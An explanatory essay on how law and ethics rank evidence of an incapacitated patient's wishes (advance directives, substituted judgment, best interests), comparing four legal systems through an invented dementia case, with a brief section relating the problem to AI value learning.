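# Ranking evidence of a person's wishes when an agent acts for someone who cannot state them

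## The problem and the three kinds of evidence

Surrogate decision-making is making a decision for someone who cannot make it. It is needed in medicine when dementia, a stroke or a brain injury leaves a patient unable to choose, and in decisions about money and property for the same reasons. Courts, legislatures and medical ethicists have worked out rules on what should guide the surrogate. Designers of AI systems that act on people's behalf have a related problem, because such a system also has to work out what someone wants from incomplete and sometimes conflicting evidence.

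An invented case shows the difficulty. At 68, Anna wrote that she did not want tube feeding if she had an incurable illness and no longer recognised her family. She is now 75 and has advanced dementia. A stroke has left her unable to swallow safely, and her doctors need to know whether to place a feeding tube. She recognises her daughter on some days, seems content, and reaches for food. Her son recalls that shortly before she lost the ability to make such decisions, she envied a friend who had "hung on" to see a grandchild.

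Anna's document counts against the tube, although one of its two conditions holds only on some days. Her behaviour seems to favour it, but reaching for a spoon shows that she wants to eat. It doesn't by itself show that she would accept a tube or that she wants a longer life. The son's recollection also favours treatment and is more recent than the document. But envy of a friend is weak evidence of an opinion about feeding tubes, and the only witness is the son, who may badly want his mother to live.

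Anna is the principal, the person being decided for, and the surrogate is the person or system that decides for her. She needs a surrogate because she lacks capacity, the legally recognised ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Capacity depends on the decision, so Anna may be able to choose between soup and custard but not to weigh the risks of a feeding tube. What she wrote at 68 is an advance directive, an instruction that a person makes while they have capacity, to take effect once they lose it. A directive can also appoint a surrogate, but Anna's does not. Her present wishes are whatever she now expresses in words or behaviour, even though she lacks capacity for the decision. The surrogate can use what her son remembers to reconstruct what she would have chosen.

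### Who decides, and on what basis

When a surrogate decides for someone who cannot state their wishes, two rankings apply, and people often confuse them. One ranks the candidates for surrogate, and the other ranks the evidence the surrogate must use. According to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, American law in the mid-1970s had not settled who was entitled to decide or what test governed the decision.

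Most American states have statutes that rank the people who may decide for someone who cannot. Illinois, for example, ranks a guardian first, followed by the spouse, adult children, parents, siblings, adult grandchildren and a close friend. Relatives of the same rank must try to agree, and if they can't, the majority decides. If Anna has no guardian or husband, her son and daughter rank equally, and if they disagree there is no majority.

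Even a perfect ranking of the people who may decide would not solve the harder problem of how to rank the evidence. If the son had sole authority, he would still need a way to weigh the document against a memory that conflicts with it. A family can have the power to decide and also have a duty to carry out an instruction that none of them likes.

### The orthodox order

Most lawyers and ethicists who write on the subject accept one such ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, presents it as the orthodox view:

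1. If the principal left an advance directive with instructions for the situation, the surrogate honours it.
2. If she left none, the surrogate applies substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided with capacity. Her past decisions and values are the raw material.
3. If the surrogate knows too little about her for that, or if she never had capacity, the surrogate applies the best interests standard and chooses what is best for her.

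"Best interests" has traditionally meant a fairly generic list of things a reasonable person would want, such as freedom from pain, comfort, and recovery of physical and mental function. The concept does not require a generic list, since what is best for someone may depend heavily on what she cares about. Legal systems differ on how much her own wishes count.

The order is based on respect for autonomy. Doctors must defer to a patient who has capacity, even when they think she is choosing badly. Defenders of the orthodox view hold that this duty continues after she loses capacity. They argue that if her choice outranked other people's opinion of her good before, it should still do so, and that others can respect it by following what she decided or by working out what she would have decided. So the surrogate starts with the evidence closest to an actual choice and turns to a general view of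 her welfare only when there is no way to tell what she chose or would have chosen.

Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, finds that most legal statutes use the same hierarchy but surrogates often depart from it. Surrogates consider the doctors' prognosis, the burdens of treatment, the patient's personality ("she is a fighter") and religion, the work of caring for her, and what they would want in her place. Only some of these are evidence of the principal's wishes.

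In Anna's case, the order's answer depends on whether the condition in her directive about recognising her family is met. If it is, the surrogate follows the directive and refuses the tube. If recognising her daughter on some days means the condition is unmet, the directive does not cover the situation, and the surrogate moves down to substituted judgment and considers the son's recollection.

No step in the order requires the surrogate to consider what Anna wants now simply because she wants it now. Her present wishes could count under best interests, since comfort and pleasure are on the traditional list, but the surrogate reaches that step only if the first two provide no guidance, and here they provide a good deal. Her wishes could also count under substituted judgment, where the surrogate works out what Anna would have chosen in the present circumstances. Those circumstances include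 her contentment, but the earlier Anna would weigh it by her own values and might have given it no weight.

The gap matters less for some patients than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes directives and substituted judgment as best suited to people who have lost consciousness, such as those in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no awareness of anything. The Quinlan case of 1976, an influential American ruling on ending life support, concerned such a patient. A patient with no awareness has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones, so nobody had to decide which should take priority. But people with dementia or the effects of a stroke often still have enjoyments and attachments, and sometimes a strong apparent interest in going on living.

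Even patients with this diagnosis may have present wishes. Graham describes an experiment in which researchers asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis or moving around her home while she lay in a scanner. Her brain showed the same patterns of activity as the brains of healthy volunteers, and the activity stopped when the researchers told her to stop. Later studies estimate that up to 15% of patients whom clinicians had rigorously diagnosed as unaware are covertly conscious. Graham concludes that surrogates for such patients should go by how the patient probably experiences her condition now and give less authority to her past wishes. Anna's contentment is visible without a scanner, but philosophers disagree sharply about whether it should outweigh her own instruction.

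### Where the order came from

Substituted judgment began with decisions about money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the English Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, had to decide whether to support a relative out of the estate of a man whom the law classed as a lunatic. Eldon, whom Rich quotes in *Your wish is my command*, considered "what the Lunatic would probably do" together with what it would benefit the man to have done. The orthodox order later put these two standards on separate steps.

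Later judges relied on the first half, sometimes on very little evidence. In an 1840 case, the Lord Chancellor granted a pension to the retired servant of an insane earl without any supporting evidence of the earl's wishes, because the court was satisfied that he would have approved. Harmon (1990), in *Falling Off The Vine*, understandably discusses the doctrine together with legal fictions, the suppositions that courts adopt for convenience whether or not they are true.

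In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky applied substituted judgment to medicine before the Quinlan case of 1976, which is usually associated with that move. The court allowed surgeons to take a kidney from Jerry Strunk, a 27-year-old ward of the state with an IQ of about 35, and give it to his brother Tommy, who was dying of kidney disease. The majority declared the doctrine broad enough to cover "all matters touching on the well-being of the ward", but it rested its decision on Jerry's interests, finding that he depended on Tommy emotionally and would be hurt more by losing him than by losing a kidney. On the orthodox view, substituted judgment could not apply to Jerry, because he had never had the capacity for such a choice and there was no judgment to reconstruct. The court split four to three, and the dissenters would have required conclusive proof that the operation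 would significantly benefit Jerry before allowing it.

Karen Quinlan was 22 and in a vegetative state on a respirator, and her father asked for authority to have it removed. In *In Re Quinlan*, as published by Justia, the New Jersey Supreme Court imagined her briefly lucid and aware of the condition to which she would soon return, and had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the machine. This is still one of the clearest illustrations of substituted judgment. The court said much less about proof. Karen had talked to friends about such situations, but the judges held that these conversations carried too little weight to show what she would have chosen. They then allowed her guardian and family to give their "best judgment" of what she would have chosen. In support, they added that they thought the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves. That is an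 argument about what people in general want, and it is weak evidence of what Karen wanted.

The opinion authorises a family to reconstruct Anna's choice. But the son is recalling a casual conversation, and the judges found that sort of testimony too weak to establish Karen's wishes. Anna also put something in writing, which Karen had not done.

Written instructions have a separate origin. According to *The living will system in mainland China*, the American lawyer Luis Kutner proposed the living will in 1969 by analogy with property law. He reasoned that if a competent person may decide in advance who gets her house, she should also be able to decide in advance how doctors treat her at the end of her life. California passed the first American statute, the Natural Death Act, in 1976, and other states followed. *End-of-life considerations in the ICU in Japan* says that the Quinlan case prompted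 the Californian law.

### Value learning

Value learning is a family of methods by which an AI system infers what a person wants from their words, choices or other evidence. Its appeal is that nobody can list in advance everything they care about, and a system that pursues an incomplete list may do damage. In a common set-up, the designers assume that the person has a reward function, a numerical statement of how good each outcome is, which the system cannot see. The system receives the person's instructions and observes some of their choices. The designers also supply an assumption about how people with given preferences speak and behave, for instance that they usually choose what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes. The system then infers which reward functions would make the person's words and choices likely, and takes the action that scores best on its estimate.

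A man tells a program that orders his groceries to buy no biscuits, but on four evenings out of five he adds biscuits to the basket himself. The program has no fixed rule for ranking the instruction against his choices, because it treats both as evidence of the same hidden quantity, his preferences. How many biscuits it buys depends on how reliable its designers assumed each kind of evidence to be. It will buy few if they assumed that people state their considered preferences and snack on impulse, and many if they assumed that choices show what people really want. Researchers call an error in this assumed relation between preferences and evidence misspecification, and more evidence of the same kind may not correct it. The man can complain if the program gets his preferences wrong, but a principal who has lost capacity may have no effective way to tell her surrogate, human or machine, that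 it has misread her.

### Evidence or decision

In the grocery example, an instruction is only evidence of what the person wants. The law of surrogate decision-making is less consistent. In the orthodox order, as ethicists usually state it, the surrogate honours a directive "as an aid to Substituted Judgment", which makes the document very good evidence of what the principal would have chosen. Kutner's analogy with property implies that the directive is a decision the surrogate must carry out, just as an executor carries out a valid will without asking whether the person who made it would have changed her mind about the house.

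The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of the stronger reading, which he called precedent autonomy. As Graham describes it, others should respect a person's past decision as an exercise of her autonomy, whether or not it is a good guide to her present interests. The decision holds even when it conflicts with those interests, because she has made no later autonomous choice to replace it.

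The law and value learning share the question of whether an instruction is evidence of what someone wants or a decision that binds whoever acts for them. If Anna's document is evidence, its age matters, and so does how much she understood about dementia at 68. Her surrogate weighs it against other evidence, such as the son's recollection and Anna's reaching for food, and enough such evidence could outweigh it. If the document is a decision, the surrogate asks whether it was valid, whether Anna withdrew it while she still could, and whether it covers her current condition, in which she knows her daughter only on some days. The remark about the friend then matters only if it amounted to a withdrawal or helps to show what she meant in the document. Her contentment doesn't bear on any of these questions unless the law lets a principal who lacks capacity cancel an instruction she made when she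 had it.

The analogy with a will is weakest here because Anna is alive, and the surrogate's decision will determine what happens to her next. A will takes effect after its maker has died, when nothing done to the house can please or hurt her.

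## How four legal systems order the evidence

Legislatures in the United States, England and Wales, Germany and Ontario have each settled differently whether an instruction like Anna's is evidence or a decision. All four give real force to a choice that a person made while she had capacity, but they disagree about the form the choice must take and how closely it must match what later happens. In Anna's case, the match is the harder question because she still recognises her daughter on some days.

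### United States

In the United States, state law governs health-care decisions, so there is no single national rule. The *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) is a model statute that each state legislature can adopt, alter or ignore. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, wrote it to replace its 1993 version.

Section 17 requires the surrogate to follow the person's direction in an advance directive "and other goals, preferences, and wishes", as far as the surrogate knows them or can reasonably find them out. The orthodox order gives a directive its own step, but Section 17 puts it on the same step as all other evidence of what the person wanted. The drafters supplied no rule for cases in which the directive and the person's other wishes conflict.

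The surrogate relies on the person's best interest only when there is no direction and no reasonable way to find out what she wanted. The surrogate must then give "primary consideration" to what the person now communicates, in words or otherwise, and also consider her values and the treatment's risks and benefits. The Uniform Law Commission's official comment gives the examples of a patient who expresses pain during a treatment and one who takes pleasure in some activity.

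The comment also lets a surrogate consider present wishes at an earlier stage, because the preferences that guide the surrogate need not all date from before the loss of capacity. Anna's reaching for food could therefore count alongside her document. But the comment describes the surrogate's task at this stage as making the decision the person would have made if able. A surrogate who takes that literally might give little weight to a pleasure that Anna would have discounted before she lost capacity.

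Elsewhere in the Act, an instruction looks more like a decision. Section 21 obliges doctors and hospitals to comply with a patient's instruction and with any reasonable interpretation of it by her surrogate. A guardian may depart from a directive only if the court that appointed the guardian expressly orders it. The model form in section 11 includes a warning that the agent, the surrogate a patient appoints, must follow her instructions "even if your Agent thinks something else would be better for you". She can mark a box to let the agent depart from them in what the agent believes is her best interest. The Commission included the box because of a growing concern that people write detailed instructions without enough information and that their preferences later change. Anna appointed no agent, so she gave nobody that permission.

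An instruction has very few requirements. Section 2 defines it as a direction, "whether or not in a record", that indicates a person's goals, preferences or wishes about care, and section 7 adds no formalities. Anna's document needs no witness, and she could have given the same instruction aloud. The Commission reasoned that people give instructions in many ways, and that procedural requirements would discourage them and might infringe long-established rights. It set stricter rules for appointing an agent, which requires a signed record and an adult witness. Anyone who receives a directive may assume that it is genuine and still in effect unless there is good cause to think otherwise.

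Under section 7, a later instruction revokes an earlier one to the extent that they conflict, wherever each appears. If Anna's remark about her friend was an instruction, it revoked the conflicting part of her document, even though it was spoken and only her son heard it. That reading is strained, because the remark expressed envy and gave no direction about her own care. It fits better among her "other goals, preferences, and wishes", where it can influence the surrogate without revoking anything. The Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Health Care* (2026), which would adopt a modified version of the Act, would remove the doubt. It would let an instruction revoke a directive only if the person expressly states, while she has capacity, that she intends it to.

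The form also contains a choice about tube feeding that closely resembles Anna's. The writer can refuse food and liquids by tube if she has a condition that she is not expected to recover from and that prevents her from "communicating with people I care about, caring for myself, and recognizing family and friends". Because of the word "and", a patient who cannot care for herself but still knows her sister would seem not to meet the test. Anna's shorter wording also leaves the threshold unclear, since it doesn't specify whether she meant the first day she failed to recognise her daughter or the last day she succeeded.

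Her surrogate therefore has considerable control over the result. If the surrogate reasonably takes "no longer recognised" to mean that she has lost reliable recognition, the instruction applies, and the doctors must respect that interpretation and withhold the tube. If the surrogate takes it to mean complete loss, the instruction doesn't yet apply. The surrogate must then consider what the document shows about the life she feared, what she said about the friend and how she behaves now, none of which ranks above the others. Section 23 protects a surrogate who makes a good-faith effort to comply with section 17, even if the decision is unreasonable, according to the Uniform Law Commission's comment. Two surrogates acting in good faith could therefore reach opposite decisions without either being liable.

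Placing the tube could also make it harder to remove later. Section 19 covers people with a long-term disability who routinely depend on artificial nutrition and have a history of using it without objection. A surrogate may not stop the nutrition while the person needs it unless the person expressly authorised this in an instruction, or the person's health has sharply and permanently declined and they have neither directed otherwise nor expressed a desire for the treatment. If Anna lived with a tube for some years, her surrogate might have to satisfy this rule, and a gesture suggesting that she wanted the tube could be enough to prevent its withdrawal.

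At least three states have enacted the Act. Delaware did so in September 2024 (BillSponsor, *Delaware Senate Bill 309*, 2024), and the Delaware Code's *Duties of agent and default surrogate* (2025) repeats section 17 almost word for word. The Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in effect since 1 January 2026, keeps the same rule on later instructions and choice about tube feeding. Oklahoma enacted the Act in May 2026, effective July 2027. In March 2026, Hawaii's bill was in committee (LegiList, *SB 3077 SD2*, 2026), and a Virginia committee put off a bill until 2027 (PolicyRisk, *VA HB548 2027*, 2026).

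Oklahoma's version could change the result for Anna. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Roe Praises Signing of Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026), nobody may withhold food and liquids necessary to sustain life unless the patient specifically directed it in her advance directive. If this rule covers tube feeding, a surrogate there could not refuse the tube by reconstructing what Anna would have chosen. The surrogate could refuse it only if Anna's advance directive specifically said to and the directive's conditions were met.

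Even when a family wants the tube, the Act lets clinicians refuse care that is contrary to generally accepted standards, provided they try to arrange a transfer and keep the patient alive and comfortable in the meantime. Delaware and Utah limit how long that duty lasts, while Oklahoma requires treatment until the transfer happens, as *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) notes.

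### England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 separates one kind of instruction from all other evidence. An "advance decision" is a refusal of specified treatment by an adult with capacity. Section 26 gives a valid and applicable advance decision the same effect as a refusal the patient makes today with capacity. Nobody then considers her best interests, and her family cannot consent on her behalf. A request for treatment never has this force, because even a patient with capacity cannot compel doctors to treat her.

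Under sections 24 and 25 Anna's refusal would have to pass these tests:

- **Validity.** She had capacity when she made it and did not withdraw it while she still had capacity. She did not later give an attorney authority over the same treatment, and she has done nothing else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision.
- **Applicability.** She now lacks capacity for the decision. The treatment is the one she named, and every circumstance she specified is present. There are no reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which she did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision.
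- **Extra formalities for life-sustaining treatment.** The refusal is in writing, with her signature (or that of someone signing for her at her direction) and a witness's. It includes a statement that it applies even if her life is at risk.

Anna's written refusal would not bind her doctors if no one had witnessed it, however clear her meaning. Even a witnessed refusal would fail if she had not stated that it applied even at the risk of her life.

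Even if Anna did everything correctly, the requirement that every specified circumstance be present is a serious obstacle, because she recognises her daughter on some days. The exception for unanticipated circumstances might be another. Anna may not have foreseen that she would be content, but there must also be reasonable grounds to think that foreseeing it would have changed her mind. Someone who expects to lose her memory might well foresee contentment and refuse anyway. The son could argue that her envy of the friend was "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal, but envy is slight evidence compared with what judges have usually had. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), decided before the Act, a young woman had signed a refusal of blood as a Jehovah's Witness and later became engaged to a Muslim man, promising to take up his faith. The judge held that the refusal no longer applied.

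The Act favours treatment when a refusal is in doubt. It protects a doctor who treats a patient unless the doctor is satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and doctors may keep Anna alive while a court decides. Even a binding refusal would not stop nurses from offering her food and drink by mouth, which the Act's code of practice classes as basic care. Tube feeding counts as treatment, so a refusal can cover it.

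All other evidence goes into the best-interests decision under section 4. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, "in particular" any relevant written statement she made with capacity, as well as the beliefs and values that would probably influence her and any other factors she would probably consider. They must also consult her family and carers where practicable. Parliament assigned no weights to these factors. The section singles out written statements but does not rank them above other evidence of her wishes, such as a smile or a remembered conversation.

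The courts have since given more weight to the person's own wishes. In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), David James was in intensive care on a ventilator after a series of infections and organ failures. The hospital sought a declaration that it could lawfully withhold resuscitation and certain other treatments if he got worse. The trial judge refused, noting the pleasure James took in his family's visits. The Court of Appeal granted the declaration, and James died soon afterwards. In the Supreme Court, Lady Hale held that the trial judge had applied the law correctly, but that James's condition had deteriorated enough by the time of the Court of Appeal's decision to justify the declaration. She wrote that the purpose of the best interests test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view".

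She rejected the suggestion that judges should ask what a reasonable patient would think, whereas the Quinlan court appealed to what the overwhelming majority of people would choose. She also held that a patient's wishes do not automatically prevail and may be impossible to discover. Decision-makers must consider the patient's welfare in the widest sense, what the treatment involves, and its prospects of success.

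*Briggs v Briggs* (2016) went further. A severe brain injury had left Paul Briggs in a minimally conscious state, with limited and inconsistent awareness. His doctors wanted to continue feeding him artificially and move him to rehabilitation, while his wife asked the court to let him die. He had made no written advance decision. Mr Justice Charles heard from Briggs's family about his character and what he had said, and concluded that Briggs would have refused further treatment. The judge held that when a court can establish with sufficient certainty what the person would have decided, that decision should generally prevail over the very strong presumption in favour of preserving life. This approach is close to substituted judgment, although the statute doesn't use the term.

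An English court would most likely decide Anna's case on her best interests, with her document as one important piece of evidence. The court would try to see the choice as she would, and *Briggs* would support refusing the tube if the judge could be sure enough that she would have refused it in her present state. Her recognition of her daughter and her son's recollection make it difficult to be that sure, and without that certainty the presumption in favour of life carries more weight. The presumption is a weaker reason for using a tube if it would do her little good. The American Geriatrics Society advises against feeding tubes in advanced dementia and recommends careful feeding by hand, and an English judge would want medical evidence on whether a tube would help Anna before deciding.

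### Germany

German law has the most explicit ranking of the four. The rules have been in section 1827 of the Civil Code since January 2023, when they moved there from section 1901a, and the same order applies to a representative whom a court appoints and to one whom the patient chose herself:

1. If the patient made a living will that fits her current life and treatment situation, the representative must express her will and see that others carry it out.
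2. If there is no living will, or it doesn't fit, the representative looks for treatment wishes. These can be spoken wishes about a particular treatment, or written ones that fall short of a living will.
3. Without such wishes, the representative works out her presumed will from concrete indications, such as earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions and other personal values.

A general view of what is good for patients matters only when the representative has exhausted every source and still can't establish what the patient wanted. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court in civil matters, has held that protecting life then takes priority.

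A living will must be in writing and signed by an adult with the capacity to consent. It needs no witness, notary or renewal. The writer can revoke it at any time and in any form, though lawyers dispute whether she needs capacity to do so. It applies at any stage of any illness, so it doesn't matter that Anna may be years from dying. But it must consent to or prohibit *specific* treatments, and the Federal Court of Justice has explained over several years what that means.

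The 2016 decision concerned a woman who had had a stroke and was fed through a tube. She had signed documents refusing "life-prolonging measures" in several situations, including severe and permanent brain damage. One daughter, who held her power of attorney, wanted the feeding to continue, and two others wanted it to stop. The court held that a refusal of life-prolonging measures is not specific enough by itself. The document must also name particular treatments or describe illnesses or treatment situations clearly enough, and the court found permanent brain damage too vague. German newspapers reported the ruling as a warning that many existing living wills might be worthless.

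The court softened the effect in 2017, in a case about a woman who had been in a vegetative state since 2008. Her 1998 document also refused life-prolonging measures, but for a situation in which she had no prospect of regaining consciousness. Her son wanted to end the tube feeding and her husband objected. The lower court had found the document too general. The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back, because a specific description of the situation can make up for general wording about treatment, and judges must interpret the document as a whole before dismissing it. The court had already held in 2016 that people need not foresee their own future as patients in detail.

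The same case returned to the Federal Court of Justice in 2018. The woman's son had been trying to have her living will carried out since 2014. With an expert's help, the lower court had established that she would not regain consciousness, so her situation was the one she had described. The Federal Court of Justice upheld this and added that she had made the decision herself, so neither her representative's consent nor a court's approval was needed. A German living will that is specific and fits the patient's situation therefore counts as the patient's own decision.

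Anna's document would pass the test of specificity more easily than either woman's, because it names tube feeding. The difficulty is again whether her situation matches the one she described. If a doctor and her representative agree that it does, she will not be tube-fed. If they disagree about her will, they need a court ruling. If the document doesn't fit her situation, it still counts as an earlier written statement when the representative works out her presumed will.

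The representative would probably consider the son's recollection at the same stage. Anna's remark to him was about a friend's survival, so it is hard to treat as a wish about treatment. The Federal Court of Justice gives most weight to wishes that the patient expressed recently, that relate concretely to the treatment in question, and that show what she was aiming for. Anna's remark is recent but has little connection to feeding tubes, while her document has that connection but is seven years old. A representative who cannot decide between them must choose to preserve her life, which here means at least trying the tube if her doctor considers it medically appropriate.

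### Ontario

Ontario's Health Care Consent Act (1996) has no special category for written directives and instead uses the word "wish". Under section 5, a person with capacity can express a wish about treatment in a power of attorney, in any other written form, orally "or in any other manner". A later wish prevails over an earlier one if the person had capacity when she expressed it, so a spoken wish can override an earlier signed document.

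Under section 21, the surrogate must follow any known wish that applies to the circumstances and that the patient expressed with capacity after turning 16. If there is no such wish, or it is impossible to comply with, the surrogate decides in the patient's best interests. The surrogate must then consider the values and beliefs the patient held with capacity and would still act on, any non-binding wishes, and a list of medical questions, including whether the treatment is likely to improve her condition and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Anna's present wishes are among the non-binding wishes, so the surrogate must consider them, but they have no special rank.

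In Ontario, unlike in England, the wish is addressed to the surrogate. A doctor who finds Anna's document normally cannot act on it alone and has to get consent or refusal from whoever decides for her. If the son and daughter have equal authority and disagree, a public official called the Public Guardian and Trustee decides under the same rules.

The surrogate can't override an applicable wish simply because following it seems harsh, but section 36 allows one exception. The surrogate or the doctor can ask the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal, for permission to accept a treatment that the patient had refused. The Board must be satisfied that the patient would probably consent now, because the likely result of the treatment is significantly better than anyone would have anticipated in comparable circumstances when she expressed her wish. Someone who refused chemotherapy decades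 ago for a cancer that doctors can now usually cure is an obvious candidate. The Board cannot use section 36 to let a surrogate refuse a treatment that the patient had asked for.

It probably doesn't help Anna's son. Tube feeding has not changed radically in the seven years since she wrote her document, and the treatment didn't cause her unexpected contentment. The English exception for unanticipated circumstances is broader because it covers changes in the patient's life as well as in medicine. A doctor can also rely on it without first going to a tribunal.

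The son has a better argument on whether the wish applies at all. In *Conway v Jacques* (2002), which concerned a psychiatric patient's earlier refusal of medication, the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that surrogates should not apply wishes mechanically and must interpret even absolute wishes in light of the circumstances in which the patient expressed them. Under section 35, Anna's surrogate or doctor can ask the Board for directions if her wish or its application to her situation is unclear, and both seem unclear here. The surrogate would have to refuse the tube if the Board decided that the wish applies, and would otherwise decide according to Anna's best interests, taking into account both her values and the medical prospects.

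Ontario is also where the son's memory could most undermine the document. Suppose Anna had told him, "If I can't swallow, let them feed me by tube, I want to see the grandchildren." That would be a later wish, expressed while she had capacity, and it would replace what she wrote. The Uniform Act would lead to the same result. What she actually said is weaker evidence because it is much less definite, not because it was spoken.

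### Capacity, fit and recency

Capacity, relevance to the situation and recency often matter more than whether an instruction is in writing. In all four systems, an instruction is binding only if the person had capacity when giving it. All four also release the surrogate from an instruction that does not cover the situation. Whatever Anna signed, her case depends in every system on whether her instructions cover her situation. Ontario and the Uniform Act let a later instruction given with capacity replace an earlier one, even if only the earlier one is in writing. England and Germany have no general rule that the latest statement prevails, but both let a person with capacity withdraw a written refusal orally.

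Writing is strictly required only for an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment in England and a living will in Germany. A spoken wish can still lead to the same medical result, as it did for Paul Briggs in England and as treatment wishes can under German law, but the family has to do more first. Briggs's wife needed a judge to establish what he would have wanted, whereas a valid and applicable document would have bound his doctors directly. Anyone relying on a spoken wish also has to prove it, and the strength of proof required varies between jurisdictions.

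A good document can still take years to enforce if relatives disagree about whether it applies to the situation, as the German family found. Anna might have avoided most of this difficulty by adding one sentence to explain what she meant by recognising her family. A witness's signature would have helped her only in England.

| System | Order of evidence | Tests for a written instruction | Result for Anna |
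|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Uniform Act, 2023) | Directive and other known wishes together, unranked; then best interest, with primary consideration for present communications | No formalities; must cover the situation; a later instruction revokes an earlier one where they conflict | No tube if the surrogate reasonably finds her conditions met; otherwise the surrogate weighs her other wishes. Oklahoma's rule on food and liquids may require the tube if they are not met |
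| England and Wales (Mental Capacity Act 2005) | Valid and applicable advance refusal; then an unranked best-interests list, in which courts give the person's wishes great weight | Capacity, no withdrawal or clearly inconsistent conduct, exact fit, no unanticipated circumstances that would have changed her decision; for life-sustaining treatment also writing, signature, witness and a statement that it applies even if life is at risk | Probably not binding; a best-interests decision that depends on how certain her own choice is and what a tube could achieve |
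| Germany (Civil Code, section 1827) | Living will that fits; then treatment wishes; then presumed will; protection of life if her will remains unknown | Writing, adulthood and capacity; specific treatments or sufficiently definite situations; fit with the current situation | Specific enough; no tube if it fits; otherwise her presumed will decides, and doubt favours the tube if it is medically appropriate |
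| Ontario (Health Care Consent Act) | Latest applicable wish expressed with capacity, written or spoken; then best interests | Capacity and age 16 or over; must apply to the circumstances; a tribunal may permit a refused treatment if its likely result is now significantly better | No tube if the wish applies, which the tribunal can decide; otherwise a best-interests decision |

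## Present wishes that contradict an earlier instruction

Anna has not taken back her written instruction, and she may no longer remember writing it. But she seems content and reaches for food, and a surrogate who refuses the feeding tube may shorten a life she appears to enjoy. Her behaviour contradicts her instruction only if the instruction applies while she still recognises her daughter on some days.

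Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether an earlier choice keeps its authority over someone in Anna's position. Legislators and judges have mostly let a person without capacity decide some matters by what she now wants, while giving her little influence over others.

### The authority of the earlier self

Ronald Dworkin's defence of precedent autonomy depends on distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what a person judges important in a life, such as raising her children well or keeping her independence. As Graham explains, Dworkin gave critical interests more weight and thought that satisfying one could make a person's life better even if she never knew. He also thought that people want their lives to end in a way that fits how they have lived.

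Dworkin valued autonomy because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, so he thought Anna's last autonomous decision should stand. He also uses the distinction to argue from her welfare. He holds that her critical interests matter most to her welfare and that she can't form new ones, so her carers must go by those she had. Even a surrogate who cared only about Anna's welfare would then have a reason to refuse the tube.

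Dworkin thought a patient's earlier wishes should override her present ones only when she can no longer act, in any part of her life, from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". He did not think that losing capacity for one medical decision was enough.

Dworkin's view may not require refusing the tube in Anna's case, because she did not write down why recognition mattered to her. If she cared most about being a mother who knew her children, part of what she valued survives on the days when she knows her daughter, and a surrogate who follows Dworkin has a reason to read the condition in her instruction strictly. If she feared indignity and chose recognition as a convenient sign of how far she had declined, her good days give the surrogate much less reason to do so.

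The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had already argued in 1986 that a surrogate decides about the patient as she is now. A decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Anna did not get the old age she wanted, but her surrogate cannot repair that for the woman of 68. On this view, the surrogate should ask what would be good for Anna from now on, and her contentment is strong evidence of that.

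According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin answers that only experiential interests expire in this way. There is no point in giving a grown woman the doll she wanted as a child if she would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, others can look after it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin added that the interests a person has chosen for herself remain her most important ones as long as she exists, even if she no longer understands them.

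The sailor loses nothing when his friends look after the boat, but Anna could lose months she would enjoy. The sailor's case shows that past interests can still count. To show that they outweigh present ones, Dworkin also needs the claim that critical interests matter more. Dresser later questioned how many people have the kind of life plan he described, since many take life as it comes.

Dresser also raised a more radical doubt, that the patient may no longer be the person who wrote the instruction. According to one influential theory, a person continues to exist only while enough of her psychology survives, including her memories, intentions and character. Severe dementia destroys much of this. If it destroys enough, the patient is a different person, and the writer of the instruction had no right to refuse treatment for her.

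David DeGrazia replies that human beings may not essentially be persons in such a demanding sense. If they are essentially conscious minds of a simpler kind, someone can lose the abilities that make her a person and still be the same individual. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend the earlier self's authority even if a new individual has appeared. They hold that she has something like a property right over a successor who is not a person, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. Extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial because, unlike a corpse, it can feel.

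If Anna is a new individual, as the identity argument claims, then the visitor she recognises is not her daughter, and the savings that pay for her care belong to somebody else. Few people who want to set her instruction aside would accept those conclusions. Her recognition of her daughter is also some evidence that she is still the same person.

### What survives the loss of capacity

Other critics accept that Anna is the same individual but deny that she has lost everything that gives a person's wishes authority. Agnieszka Jaworska, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the dispute, points out that the capacity for autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world, and that dementia can separate the two. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe that family ties matter but be too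 confused to act on that belief.

Dworkin would say that this patient has lost her authority because she cannot govern her own life. Jaworska thinks that her values are enough to give her that authority, and that a surrogate's job includes helping her act on them. If such a patient once prized her independence and now cares only about her family, the surrogate should go by what she cares about now.

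The surrogate would then have to find out whether Anna values her daughter or just feels better when her daughter is in the room. Recognising her daughter is not enough to show that Anna values her. Better evidence would be Anna trying to comfort her daughter when she looks tired, or being upset at having forgotten a visit. Anna's dementia is advanced, so she may have lost the capacity to value as well. Her reaching for food shows appetite, which is not a value in Jaworska's sense.

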